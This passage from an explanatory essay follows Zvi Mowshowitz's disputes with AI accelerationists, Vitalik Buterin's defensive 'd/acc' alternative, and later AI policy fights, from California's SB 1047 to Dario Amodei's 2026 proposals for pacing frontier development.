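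Mowshowitz was much harsher about Solana in December, after Solana described effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a funny meme, not a cult or even a movement. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, arguing that memes don't write manifestos or demand that people declare which side they are on. One of his readers thought the distinction was unimportant, since people who share a meme often do both. Solana's description is probably fair to many who put "e/acc" in their profiles as a joke, but less so to the movement's founder.

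### Three reasons to accelerate

In May 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that many accelerationists, probably most, were acting out of despair. They believed governments had blocked every other source of growth, or they could no longer imagine a good future, so they were willing to gamble on AI. He thought many would change their minds if society allowed more building and their own prospects improved.

An accelerationist reader told Mowshowitz this would never happen. The reader had dropped out of medical school after concluding that hospitals weren't seriously trying to defeat death, and he expected everyone alive to die of ageing unless AI prevented it. Mowshowitz answered that campaigners for more housing were already winning some battles and that research on ageing would improve. He also conceded that if he didn't care whether humanity continued after his death, he would gamble on AI too. For this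 kind of accelerationist, then, the argument depends on both how dangerous AI is and how much other people's future matters.

Other accelerationists expect AI to turn out well without special precautions. To explain this optimism, a reader of Mowshowitz's December post shared a friend's argument that e/acc supporters trust markets to keep AI's behaviour in line with what people want, because killing everyone would destroy economic value. This is an argument about safety, and Mowshowitz can dispute it by asking whether markets would still serve humans once AIs did most of the buying and selling.

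A few people accept that machines may replace humanity. Mowshowitz placed Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of e/acc and one of Andreessen's patron saints, in this group. He condemned Forbes in the strongest terms for having just revealed Jezos's identity, but maintained that Jezos favours actions that Mowshowitz thinks would probably kill everyone. He stressed that perhaps only 15% of people who use the e/acc label agree with this.

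Several readers thought Mowshowitz had misread Jezos, and they quoted the movement's founding text. Supporters claim "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence, but they want consciousness to survive and spread. They expect conscious systems to outcompete unconscious ones, so they see no need to fear a future full of intelligent machines that experience nothing. Nobody in the discussion had good evidence for this prediction. If it is wrong, Jezos's plan fails by his own standard. Mowshowitz would reject the plan either way, because he wants people to survive.

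Hanson raised a similar objection. Mowshowitz had described him as expecting human extinction, and Hanson asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are now so different from them. Mowshowitz apologised and changed the wording to say that Hanson expects machines to replace biological humans and regards those machines as our descendants, while Mowshowitz would call that extinction. The comparison with distant ancestors is imperfect, since their descendants gradually became us, whereas AI could replace living people quickly and against their will.

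Mowshowitz judged the manifesto most harshly in the December post, where he called its position "Lawful Stupid", a joke from role-playing games about characters who follow a code so rigidly that they act foolishly. He was particularly angry at accelerationists who divide everyone into supporters of acceleration and "doomers" or "decels", since this makes enemies of people who agree with them about nearly everything else. He also thought it was bad politics, because the public outside Silicon Valley didn't share the accelerationists' assumptions.

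### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a way out of this division in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has been enormously good for people. But he argues that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies trying to maximise profit won't automatically choose the best direction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* explains that he thinks AI could be an exception to the rule that technology benefits humanity, but that he doesn't want governments to take control of it.

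He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. If defence is easy, a society can remain free without handing great power to a central authority. This lets him answer Andreessen's charge that caution leads to control, and it gives people who worry about AI something to build.

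The approach is weakest if one developer can suddenly pull far ahead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that if all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, a developer with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead. If more capable AIs also improve at a faster rate, the lead grows. For example, if each AI's capability grew at a rate proportional to its square, and two developers started at 1.1 and 1, the first would reach about 9.2 by the time the second reached 5, a lead of 83%. In the worst case, Buterin said, whoever makes a sudden breakthrough could find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over. Defenders would then have no time to respond.

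Mowshowitz liked Buterin's essay. He named a weekly post after it, *AI 40 A Vision from Vitalik*, and in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* he described Buterin's version of techno-optimism as a promising path from a credible messenger. But he is more willing than Buterin to involve governments. In *AI #35* he had supported both monitoring the computing power that companies use for AI and a minimal set of binding international rules. He thinks nobody should build sufficiently powerful AI before people can control it, so better defences alone would not be enough for him.

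Buterin has kept to his position. HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, later quoted him as favouring a positive direction over "undifferentiated acceleration". Andreessen's firm, a16z, has also featured him in *Who Controls AI Acceleration*, a debate with Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account.

### From manifestos to laws

In 2024 Mowshowitz supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Andreessen's firm campaigned against. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm said it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Legislators passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it, which counts against Andreessen's theory that large AI companies seek regulation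 to keep out competitors.

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in backing Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates who prefer a single national AI policy to differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. It isn't improper for a company to defend its interests, but Andreessen tells readers to be suspicious of people who profit from the AI policies they recommend, and this advice applies to his own firm.

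By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for it to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him. These men are hard to describe as enemies of technology, though Andreessen could call them Bootleggers, his term for people who support regulation because they stand to profit from it.

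Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which Andreessen's manifesto lists as an enemy.

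Mowshowitz has good reason to take that charge seriously, since he considers capture a common failure of regulation. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and officials with the power to block training could use it to protect companies they favour. But Amodei aims his rules at the leading laboratories, so they wouldn't apply to most start-ups. The waiting period would also delay Anthropic, although delaying every competitor might help a leading company keep its position.

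Legislators could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting smaller developers and choosing testers who have no stake in the results. Mowshowitz, who had no AI company to protect, had already called mandatory audits and legal liability "very good ideas" in October 2023, three years before Amodei published his plan.
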